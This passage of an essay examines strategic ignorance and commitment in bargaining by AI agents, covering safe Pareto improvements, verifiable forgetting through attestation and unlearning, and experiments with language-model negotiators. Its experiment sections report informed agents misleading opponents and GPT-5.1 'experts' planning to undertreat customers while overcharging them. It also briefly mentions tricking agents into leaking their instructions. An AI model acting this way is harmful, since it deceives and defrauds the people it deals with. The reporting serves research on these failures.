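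Now suppose Alice never thought of crazy predictors until she saw her opponent dare. A closed-minded agent would ignore the new thought and dare, even if that meant a crash. An open-minded Alice might decide that she should have assigned a 20% probability to crazy predictors. She then swerves, because she would have lost 2 on average by always daring. But an ordinary predictor can foresee this and dare to make her think of crazy predictors. She then loses 1 to an opponent who would have swerved if he had known she was closed-minded.

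Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the plan that is best by its revised beliefs and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best plan, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent. So an open-minded agent can still gain from strategic ignorance, because it would do better against ordinary predictors if they knew it could never conceive of a crazy predictor.

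### Committing first and looking afterwards

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more hopeful about how artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would handle commitments. It argues that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent can think for a very long time about what to demand, provided it commits before it simulates the other agent and reads that agent's commitment. The agent still needs to be ignorant, but only of the other agent's commitment and only until it makes its own.

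Agents that commit blind may still demand too much, so the post adds a rule to limit the damage. Suppose two agents share a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, because 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47. Without the second penalty, an agent could demand 70% at no risk, since it would keep 49% even if the other side objected. The rule destroys more of the pie when agents misjudge each other badly. If each demanded 60% and allowed the other 40%, they would destroy 60% of the pie and end up with 20% each.

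In April 2025, the post's author added two doubts, one of which was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced before committing. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

The second doubt, three days later, was more serious. Suppose Bob refuses all excessive demands, except those from agents that bound themselves before they could have known he would make this exception. The exception saves him from some fights, and it can't have encouraged those agents to bind themselves. But if many agents reason like Bob, the ones that bind themselves rashly do best, and agents start racing to bind themselves again. The argument for the rule now relies on a weaker claim, that it can stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

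A commenter thinks Bob should refuse even these agents, because that punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible, though again refusal deters only agents that foresee it. The post's author accepts that this may be the better argument but is now less certain that commitment races end fairly.

### Programs that read each other

With the right kind of program, agents can benefit from reading each other's commitments. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If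 one player submitted a different program, the other's would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

The program secures cooperation without trust or repeated dealings, but if two developers write the same rule in slightly different code, their programs defect against each other.

The players also need to know which outcome to aim for. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that results of this type allow any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players expect to defect without an agreement, so both can see that cooperation is an improvement. In Chicken, however, each may expect the other to swerve, in which case neither will agree to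 toss a coin to decide who goes first.

### Renegotiating after a clash

A renegotiation program keeps an agent's first demand and changes only what happens if the demands clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both submit renegotiation programs, they still make these demands, but after the clash both propose to fight for control without the device. If only one submits such a program, that agent behaves as it would have without one.

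*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions on its beliefs, each agent prefers to use renegotiation and to accept any renegotiated outcome needed to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. An agent's minimum is the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

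Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and a fight would leave each with −50. An agent's worst efficient outcome is getting nothing while the other takes everything, so renegotiation guarantees each at least 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that it guarantees nothing beyond this minimum. Renegotiation therefore protects agents much better from catastrophes than from ordinary failed deals. When Alice and Bob divided 100, a fight left them with nothing, so the guarantee wouldn't have helped them.

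The proof assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to other programs. Each must also expect that the other won't bargain harder against an agent that offers to renegotiate. DiGiovanni adds that one of the algorithms needs reworking because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

### Threatening something harmless

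Renegotiation is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Another is the surrogate goal, which gives an agent something extra to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what its owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the name in 2017.

Suppose an extortionist threatens to wipe a company's database unless its AI agent pays him 5. Carrying out the threat would cost him 2 and the company 10. The agent pays 70% of the time. The company then makes the agent also care about a worthless file and respond to threats against it just as it does to threats against the database. Wiping the file would cost the extortionist only 1.9, so he threatens the file instead.

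| What he threatens | Extortionist expects | Company expects |
|---|---|---|
| The database | 2.90 | −6.50 |
| The worthless file | 2.93 | −3.50 |

He demands the same amount and gets it just as often, but the company no longer loses its data when the agent refuses. The agent can also still receive good offers, unlike Schelling's victim who stays out of reach.

The improvement depends on both sides bargaining as they did before. If the agent paid only 20% of the time when someone threatened the file, the extortionist would expect to lose 0.52 by threatening it, so he would go back to threatening the database. If he demanded more because his threats had become less destructive, the company might end up worse off than without the surrogate goal. Preserving each side's demands avoids both problems without requiring the two sides to agree on what is fair.

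Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to a version of Chicken in which the second player has a third option, to concede. This gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, so she would never choose it on her own. Before the game, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and bind themselves to act on the result. The first player's payoff comes first:

| What they choose | Original game | With the agreement |
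|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Unless both papers say "dare", the second player concedes and the first pays her some of his 8. If both say "dare", a random draw decides whether they really crash (5 times in 12) or both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off, even if they disagree about who would have swerved. They will still both choose "dare" just as often, but they will lose less on average when they do. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that letting players pay each other makes such improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did.

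### Why an agent might still refuse

An agent may worry that if it accepts a safe Pareto improvement, the other side will demand more because clashes have become less harmful. DiGiovanni suggests that the agent could accept on the condition that the other side's demands don't depend on whether the agent takes part. This may not be enough, because the other side could demand 60% whether or not the agent takes part, yet have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the agent would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether the agent would need to rule this out too. The two sides may also prefer different improvements, which gives them a new bargaining problem in place of the old one.

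Safe Pareto improvements don't remove the reasons for staying ignorant either. Agents that fear exploitation may avoid learning much about each other and rely on crude signs, such as whether the other side uses these improvements. An agent that has opted out of using them might then demand more from any agent that does.

DiGiovanni thinks that AI systems will probably adopt these improvements by default, but that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war had left nobody to give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by adding a narrow exception to the rule.

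### Revealing a secret on conditions

Some deals fail because one side hides what it knows. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can commit to revealing private information only if the other side has made suitable commitments. They give sufficient conditions for efficient outcomes without a mediator and show how programs could carry out such an arrangement.

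Take the buyer for whom a product is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3. If she knows her value and hides it, the seller charges 3. Suppose her program reveals her value only to a seller's program that is bound to charge 0.70 if the value is 1 and 2.40 if it is 3. Every sale then goes through. The seller averages 1.55 instead of 1.5, and the buyer averages 0.45 instead of nothing. She reveals nothing to a seller who isn't bound, because he would charge her full value.

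The seller must be able to check what the buyer reveals, since a buyer with a value of 3 would gain by claiming 1. The buyer must be able to read the seller's program well enough to know how it will use the information. Disclosure also helps her less than the right kind of ignorance would. The seller can earn 1.5 without disclosure, so he won't accept terms that leave her more than 0.5. With the best signal of the kind Roesler and Szentes describe, he would charge 1 and she would get 1 on average.

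### Treating different outcomes as equal

An agent can also know every payoff but commit to ignoring some of the differences between them. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2022), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, give the example of a car buyer who treats prices of $20,000 and $22,000 as equally bad, and both as worse than $16,000. He can tell the two higher prices apart, but he treats them alike in the hope of getting an offer near $16,000.

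They also consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 11 and the other player gets nothing. If both players treat all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good, neither sees any gain in defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A player can't do better by switching to finer categories, because a player who cooperates gets at most 10. If that player might defect, the other does better by defecting, which leaves the first with at most 1.

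Similarly, if the delivery firm treated any total from 5 to 12 as good enough, it could ask what the other job pays and still be willing to deliver. But if the other job paid 12, the firm would have no reason to prefer delivering, because it would regard the two choices as equally good.

Halpern and colleagues find that, in a broad class of games, players who both use coarse preferences treat each other better than their exact payoffs would lead them to. When only one player uses coarse preferences, they can instead work as a threat, particularly in games where one player's aggression gives the other a reason to back off.

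Like ignorance, a commitment works only if the other side knows about it. Halpern and colleagues don't model how players learn each other's categories, though they suggest that language and experience help. Their results still hold if a player is likely enough to notice when the other adopts different categories. If players almost never notice such changes, only the ordinary equilibria remain, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

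## Making an AI agent's ignorance verifiable

A negotiator can show the other side a bet or a signed contract, but she can't show that she has forgotten something. This was one of Schelling's reasons for using a mediator. Each side gives the mediator an offer, and the mediator says only whether the two are compatible. If they aren't, neither side has learned the other's offer. Companies already pooled trade secrets in a similar way, through a statistical bureau that promised to destroy each firm's data after calculating totals and averages. Schelling added that a computer could do the mediator's job of blocking memory.

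This limit applies less to AI agents, because a developer can start an agent without a fact or delete the fact afterwards, which nobody can do to a person. But the other side must still be able to verify that the developer has done so and that nobody who knows the fact can steer the agent.

### Leaving the fact out

The simplest method is to leave a fact out of the agent's context, the text it receives before and during a task. The company selling the building could give its agent the floor plans and a price range but not the Friday deadline. If the company also shows the buyer what it gave the agent, he can see that it doesn't mention a deadline, but he can't easily tell whether the agent could infer one.

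Suppose one seller in five has a tight deadline, and 90% of those sellers tell their agent to answer every message within an hour, compared with 15% of the others. An agent given that instruction should raise its estimate of the chance of a tight deadline from 20% to 60%, and a calendar entry for the movers would confirm it. If the company leaves out deadlines only when they are tight, the agent can also infer a tight deadline from the omission, so the company has to leave them out every time. More capable agents will probably notice more of these clues, which makes facts harder to withhold from them.

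The company also knows what its agent doesn't, so a buyer who knows the company can send new instructions on Thursday will stall as before. Similarly, the first player in the card game could hand her decision to an agent that never sees the card, look at the card herself, and write "name red" in the agent's instructions. The agent would still be ignorant, but its choice would depend on the colour. So everyone who can influence the decision has to be ignorant, including the agent's owner. The first player could prove this by fixing the instructions before the dealer draws the card and letting the second player check that they haven't changed.

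Another method is to start a fresh copy of the model with no record of what came before. This hides earlier offers, threats and concessions. In *Conditional Recall* (2025), Schlegel and Sun study what players gain by visibly forgetting such things. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a carpet that the seller values at $2,000. The buyer offers $4,000, the seller asks for $10,000, and each pretends to be someone who never gives way, so they waste time until one of them concedes. If the buyer visibly forgets each round as it passes, waiting can't wear him down, because he never knows how long he has waited. There is then an equilibrium in which the seller gives in and accepts $4,000. (This assumes that only the buyer can forget.)

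An agent that restarted before every message would be in the same position as this buyer. But its owner could keep a log of the conversation and feed it back to the agent, and a seller who suspected this would have no reason to give in.

### Hardware that proves what it is running

Secure hardware offers a partial check on an agent's ignorance. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer where a program runs in isolation, so even the computer's operator can't read or alter what happens inside. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains how such hardware proves what it is running, a process called attestation. The other side sends the hardware a random number. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key. The fingerprint shows that the program is the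 agreed one, and the random number shows that the proof is new. In Duddu and He's design, the hardware also signs fingerprints of the model, its private inputs and its output.

A fingerprint identifies an input without revealing its contents, so it can't show that the input lacks a particular fact. The buyer would have to read the agent's instructions or rely on a second attested program to search them for deadlines, and either might overlook a clue. Attestation also covers only one copy of the agent, so the company could run another copy elsewhere with the full file. This does no harm if nothing the second copy learns can reach the first before the deal is done.

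*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes using a model as a trusted third party, a close modern counterpart to Schelling's computing machine. Suppose two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a model, a prompt, and the only two permitted answers, "first" and "second". The model must retain no information between uses.

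A machine that keeps no record of past questions can reveal a secret to someone who asks repeatedly. Suppose it compares a buyer's offer with a seller's minimum price, a whole number from 1 to 100, and reports only whether the offer is high enough. A buyer who can try again may offer 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range until he finds the exact minimum in at most seven attempts. The machine can't count the attempts, so something outside it has to limit them. One option Schlegel and Sun discuss is a one-time program, which runs once and then deletes its secrets.

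A mediator with a memory may profit from what it sees. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) mentions auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who has seen both can add a fake bid of 99. Sun and colleagues also warn that a mediator who vouches for agents' programs could take bribes to misreport them. Cryptographic proofs that a network ran correctly would remove the need for this kind of trust, but in 2023 they caused a 10 to 20 times slowdown even for a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

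Secure hardware is much faster, but it has limitations. Shumailov and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to ensure that no data remained after a session, so operators had to take measures such as switching them off and on again. Full attestation also requires the owner to share the code and the model, which favours open models over proprietary ones. An observer may also learn something without reading the protected memory. For example, a longer answer takes longer to produce, so Duddu and He's design pads every answer to the same length.

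### Inspecting first and forgetting afterwards

Forgetting is especially useful when people have to see information to know what it is worth. A buyer won't pay for a report he hasn't read, but once he has read it, he no longer needs to pay. A buyer who could credibly forget the report would escape this paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market where language models buy passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. Sellers' agents send the full text of a passage with a price. The buying agent reads it, and if it doesn't buy, the text is immediately deleted from its memory. When buyers could read passages before buying, instead of seeing only the titles of papers and sections, they bought only the best passage 18% more often with Llama 2, 17%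 more often with GPT-4 and 5% more often with GPT-3.5. The Llama 2 agents also wrote better answers for the same spending. When they saw only titles, their answers stopped improving once they had spent about 50 credits.

This market controls the agents and clears their memory, so the agents don't choose to forget. In a real market, sellers would have to trust whoever ran it, or check that a buyer's agent can't send a passage to the buyer before the market clears the agent's memory.

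*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure hardware for this purpose. Inside the hardware, an inventor's agent reveals the invention to an investor's agent, and the two bargain over it. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes the session.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor could simply take what he saw, the inventor would show him nothing and keep the 40. Inside the hardware, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. The investor is better off because he can't keep what his agent saw.

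Stephenson and colleagues accept that no hardware is perfectly secure, and work out how valuable a secret imperfect hardware can protect. The inventor can split the secret among several hardware providers, so that a certain number of them must collude to read it. Suppose each provider's breach has an independent 50% chance of detection, and any detection costs every colluder $10 million. A single provider then gains by stealing a secret worth more than $10 million. If three have to collude, they escape detection only one time in eight and must share the proceeds, so a secret worth up to $210 million is safe. An inventor with a more valuable secret can still reveal part of it.

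Even perfect deletion may come too late if the agent can send a hint beforehand. An investor could tell his agent to end the talks early if the invention works and late if it doesn't. He would then learn the most important fact from the timing, without paying. To prevent this, the hardware could release every result at a fixed time. Stephenson and colleagues make a related point about cryptographic proofs that reveal only one property of an invention, since just knowing that something is possible can help a rival work out how to do it.

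The agents also need to detect when they are running in secure hardware. A language model gets information about its surroundings only through its context, so a false assurance can look exactly like a true one. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play the inventor's agent and used another model to score how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

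| What the context contained | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the hardware was not secure | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was secure | 0.45 |
| The same statement and a passed attestation | 0.47 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation than after the bare statement. A passed attestation had mixed effects on disclosure, from a rise of 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a fall of 0.53 for GPT-4o. None of the models was running in secure hardware, so those that revealed more after the bare statement were relying on a false claim. An inventor would therefore be safer leaving this judgment to ordinary software, which routinely checks signatures and could withhold the invention until the check succeeds.

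### Removing knowledge from the model itself

These methods deal with facts that an agent gets during a task. A model also learns facts in training, and developers can exclude some of them by filtering the training data. Filtering suits a broad subject, such as everything about a particular company, but is little use for a reservation price, which usually doesn't exist yet when the model is trained. To check the filtering, the other side would have to search the whole training set and confirm that the developer used no other data. Even then, the model might infer the missing fact from the remaining data or look it up.

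Retraining a large model without a few documents is very expensive, so developers can instead use machine unlearning, which means adjusting the trained model until it behaves as if it had never seen them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) shows that this often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. One common method cut a model's accuracy on the material from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single round of further training on the same material brought it back to about 77%.

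That result alone proves little, because a model that had never seen the material would also learn from it. But Xu and colleagues found that training on unrelated data could restore the knowledge too, though more slowly. They found it exceptionally hard to erase knowledge permanently without damaging the rest of the model, but reported one case where this seems to have worked.

Harmless training can undo unlearning, even when the training data never mentions what was unlearned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues took a model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set named the forgotten authors and asked where they were born or what they did. The second asked for the full names of other authors, in the same form as the questions the model was meant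 to forget. The second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one setting, the first set restored none of them, while the second restored them after a few updates.

If this carries over to business data, an agent that had unlearned one customer's maximum price might recover it after routine training on other customers' records in the same format. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it.

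Unlearning is also hard to prove to others. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, judged eleven methods on four requirements. The model should lose the data requested for deletion, keep its other abilities, give outsiders no sign of what it has unlearned, and leave evidence of the deletion that its provider can show. No method met all four. The evidence comes from comparing the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the same text, so computing it requires access to both models. In a negotiation, the agent's owner would have that access and a reason to lie.

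Tiwary and colleagues' remedy raises the scores, but it uses the original model to draft every answer and rejects drafts that seem to contain the deleted data. This may be enough for a person who wants a chatbot to stop repeating her address, but it shouldn't reassure a negotiator, because the model drafting the answers still contains the information.

### Forgetting that nobody can see

Another of Schlegel and Sun's examples shows how proof of forgetting changes prices and purchases. A customer visits a shop on two days. The product is worth the same to him each day, an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shop that remembers him charges 0.30 on the first day. On the second, it charges 0.60 if he bought and 0.30 if he didn't. He foresees this, so he buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.60 to him. If the shop visibly forgets him overnight, it charges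 0.50 on both days, and he buys whenever the product is worth more than that.

The first two rows of the table give Schlegel and Sun's results, and the other two follow from the same assumptions.

| Shop's records | What the customer believes | Shop expects |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.45 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.50 |
| Deleted | Kept | 0.38 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0.56 |

A shop that really deletes its records gains nothing if the customer doesn't believe it. He still holds back on the first day, and the shop can no longer use what he did to set the second day's price. It earns 0.38 at best, less than if it had kept the records. The shop that earns most is the one he wrongly trusts. It charges 0.50 on the first day, then offers 0.25 on the second if he refused. So he has good reason to doubt an unsupported promise, and a shop that can't prove deletion may as well keep its records. (Visible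 forgetting doesn't help the customer either. He expects 0.25 from a shop that forgets him and about 0.33 from one that remembers.)

An AI agent with an empty memory is in the same position as this shop if the other side can't verify the deletion.

### Keeping the reservation price from the agent

An agent's ignorance can prevent a leak even if the other side can't see it. Someone bargaining with a language model may try to trick it into revealing its instructions, including the highest price the model's owner would pay. Duddu and He point out that a model running on secure hardware can still reveal private inputs in its answers, word for word or in paraphrase. Their design trains the model to resist such tricks and adds a second model to check its answers and rewrite any that leak. An owner can avoid much of this trouble by not telling the agent that price.

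Suppose a company would pay up to 100 for a machine and expects its agent to settle at 80. If the agent knows the limit, and there is a 25% chance that the seller learns it from the agent and charges 100, the company pays 85 on average. If the company tells the agent only that it may spend 84, the seller can't charge more than that, and the average falls to 81.

The company saves this money even if the seller doesn't know that the agent is uninformed, because the agent can't leak a limit it was never given. The building's negotiator, by contrast, gained only because the buyer knew she was ignorant. Withholding the limit is therefore closer to keeping a secret than to strategic ignorance.

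The drawback is that the agent will walk away from a seller who can't go below 90, although a deal at that price would be worth 10 to the company. The agent could refer such offers to its owner, or to a separate program that stores the real limit and answers only yes or no. But a seller who can make many offers could then find the limit by trial and error, as with the machine that compares offers, so the company would have to restrict how often the agent can ask.

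A spending limit can also work as a commitment if the other side sees it. In the NDAI proposal, the investor gives his agent a budget, mainly to limit how much its mistakes can cost him. Stephenson and colleagues note that a low budget could also push down the price for inventors whose alternatives are worth less than the budget. But the investor would lose every inventor with better alternatives, and the remaining inventors might respond by revealing only part of their inventions. The company buying the machine can use its limit of 84 in the same way, but the limit will persuade the seller to lower his price only if he can verify that nobody will authorise more.

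## What language-model negotiators do with more or less information

The theory of strategic ignorance assumes that opponents work out how to respond to a party's ignorance. Experiments suggest that many language models don't, although the ignorant party sometimes benefits anyway.

### Haggling when one side knows both limits

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had two copies of the same model haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, buyer and seller sent messages and named prices simultaneously. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. The buyer's reservation price was always above the seller's, so a deal was always worth making. Each of five models played 320 games, 80 in each of four conditions: both sides knew both reservation prices, only the seller did,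 only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's reservation price knew the range it came from.

Theory predicts that a side with better information gets most of the gain. With all five models, the uninformed side got most of it.

| Model | Buyer's share, both know | Buyer's share, only seller knows | Seller's share, both know | Seller's share, only buyer knows |
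|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the buyer's ignorance, because the seller's prompt changed too. When only the seller knew both prices, it was also told that the buyer didn't know the seller's price. When both sides knew both prices, the seller was told nothing about what the buyer knew. The higher share could come from the buyer's ignorance, from the seller being told about it, or from both.

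Ignorance may have worked here as an accidental commitment. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller who would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread opened at $3.20. The buyer, who could pay at most $2.64, raised its offer from $1.50 and settled at $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the gain. A seller who had known the buyer's limit would probably have opened lower. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly suggest that the informed side concedes toward a bold opening price from the uninformed side. A fairness norm could add to this effect, since an agent that knows both limits can aim for the midpoint while its opponent aims for more.

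Weak strategic skill also matters, since a buyer's ignorance helped it only while the seller bargained badly. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit as a seller. Before the training, a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit got 63% of the gain when bargaining with a seller who knew both limits. Against a seller trained by one of two methods, the same buyer lost money on average because it accepted prices above its own limit, and deals failed 28 percentage points more often.

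Informed agents also tried to mislead their opponents. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 2 is withholding information without misleading, and 4 is full helpfulness. Their misleading claims didn't get them better prices than their opponents got. Training a seller for profit lowered its honesty score by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

The researchers decided what each agent knew, so the other side had no refusal to interpret. An uninformed agent's success therefore does not show that it gained by refusing to learn. Language models might respond less favorably to an agent that chose to stay uninformed, as Conrads and Irlenbusch's responders did.

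### Knowing what the other side wants

Knowing the other side's priorities should help an agent trade things it cares little about for things it wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-235B in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. Informed agents got a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and the scores below run from 0 for the worst acceptable deal to 1 for an agent's ideal deal.

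| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller's loss was small enough to be due to chance, but the buyer's gain was not, and that gain was almost identical when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

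Cosentino and colleagues conclude that information modestly raises the two sides' combined score, but the scores appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the combined score rises from 0.95 to 0.99 when both sides are informed and falls to 0.87 when only the seller is.

The informed agents' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but they then made concessions without getting much in return. The most likely explanation is weak strategic skill. The prompt may have contributed by stressing the importance of reaching a deal, although it also told informed agents to offer the other side just enough to make it accept. Making agents write down a concession and a matching demand before each offer didn't help, and the share of informed pairs that failed to agree rose from 13% to 20%. The final price depended much more on the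 first price named than on how much either side cared about price, which fits the bread seller's success with a high opening price.

### When everyone knows more

Some newer models do use information to their own advantage, which can leave both sides worse off. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and told every agent to maximise its own gain. It compared agents with partial information about each other with agents that knew each other's exact values.

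In one game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. With partial information, they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Learning the exact figures cut their share of the possible gains from 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. Suppose a buyer values a product at 90 and it costs the seller 30. If they are unsure of each other's limits, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller ask 50, so they trade. If they know the limits, the buyer might bid 40 and the seller ask 80, so no trade takes place. Whichever model played the sellers, they set their asking prices further above their costs when they had exact information.

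Exact information also strengthened the first mover in bargaining over a single price. When there was time for only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer got 69% of the gain in completed deals if the two sides knew only that a deal was possible, and 97% if both knew each other's limits. Sellers who replied got 27% and less than 1%, respectively. People often block such lopsided deals, as Poulsen and Roos's second movers did, so a fairness norm learned in training can't explain these results, and bargaining power explains them better. GPT-6 Sol's deals under full information were also very one-sided with two messages, but fairly even with six, when the second mover had time to make counteroffers.

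When only one side had exact information, the informed side could still get less than its opponent if it moved second. This resembles the result with cheap goods, but here the uninformed side's advantage may come from the order of moves.

More information helped when the bargaining problem was harder. In trades involving ten kinds of resource, exact values raised the total gain for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1, for example, achieved 80% of the possible gain instead of 64%. Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact values to a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed trades for both sides to accept or reject. The four models tested this way came close to the maximum, while agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with partial information than with exact values. The researchers instructed the mediator to maximise the total gain, so the improvement can't be due only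 to who held the information.

### A buyer with a secret

Strategic ignorance also depends on whether agents draw the right conclusions from each other's offers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a buyer who knows whether demand will be high or low and a seller who knows only that both are equally likely. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. In theory, a seller who moves first should propose a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A refusal then reveals low demand, and the two sides agree in the second round. A buyer who moves first can reveal the demand through the opening offer. In equilibrium, negotiations should last an average of 1.25 rounds across the conditions tested.

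The full study had 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time, took 2.98 rounds on average, and got 95% of the possible gain before subtracting losses from delay. But sellers who moved first typically proposed about 60 units, halfway between the average demands of 40 and 80. An offer of that size does little to reveal which buyer the seller faces.

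Buyers partly understood how to use their private information. Those with low demand tried to signal it at an average rate of 65%, compared with 22% for those with high demand. High-demand buyers pretended to have low demand at a rate of 14%, while low-demand buyers almost never used that tactic. But high-demand buyers pretended least often when they were impatient, which is when in theory they should do it most. Weak strategic skill therefore explains part of the delay.

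The models also divided the gains more evenly than theory predicts. Buyers got 40% instead of about 13% when the seller was much more patient, and 71% instead of about 91% when the buyer was much more patient. The models could have been following a fairness norm, or they could have only partly understood why patience matters. A shared norm of equal division can't explain why the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's under the same prompts. Liang and Xu can't tell which part of the companies' training causes the difference.

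These results matter for a buyer who hopes to get a lower price by learning less about her own valuation. In Roesler and Szentes's model, the seller calculates exactly which price to charge her, but a seller that tends toward an even split, or follows a habit from its training, may not lower its price just because she knows less.

### Sellers who know what the customer needs

Customers who couldn't judge what they were buying got little protection from their ignorance. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer.

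Experts given no objective set prices of about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and planned to give every customer the cheap treatment but charge 8 for it. A customer who approached an expert could expect to lose 3 on average (0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3), while one who stayed away earned 1.6. No customer approached an expert in any of the 50 one-round markets. When the rules required experts to solve the customer's problem, every customer approached one.

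Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most customers entered the market, but experts kept cheating them. Customers facing self-interested experts they could recognise from earlier rounds earned a total of 55, but would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. They paid attention to prices but not to what the experts stood to gain by cheating, which again shows a lack of strategic skill.

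Prompts telling the experts to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff, nearly eliminated deliberate undertreatment in the one-round markets. Without such instructions, whatever norms GPT-5.1 had learned in training weren't enough to prevent it.

### Contests, field trials and leaked limits

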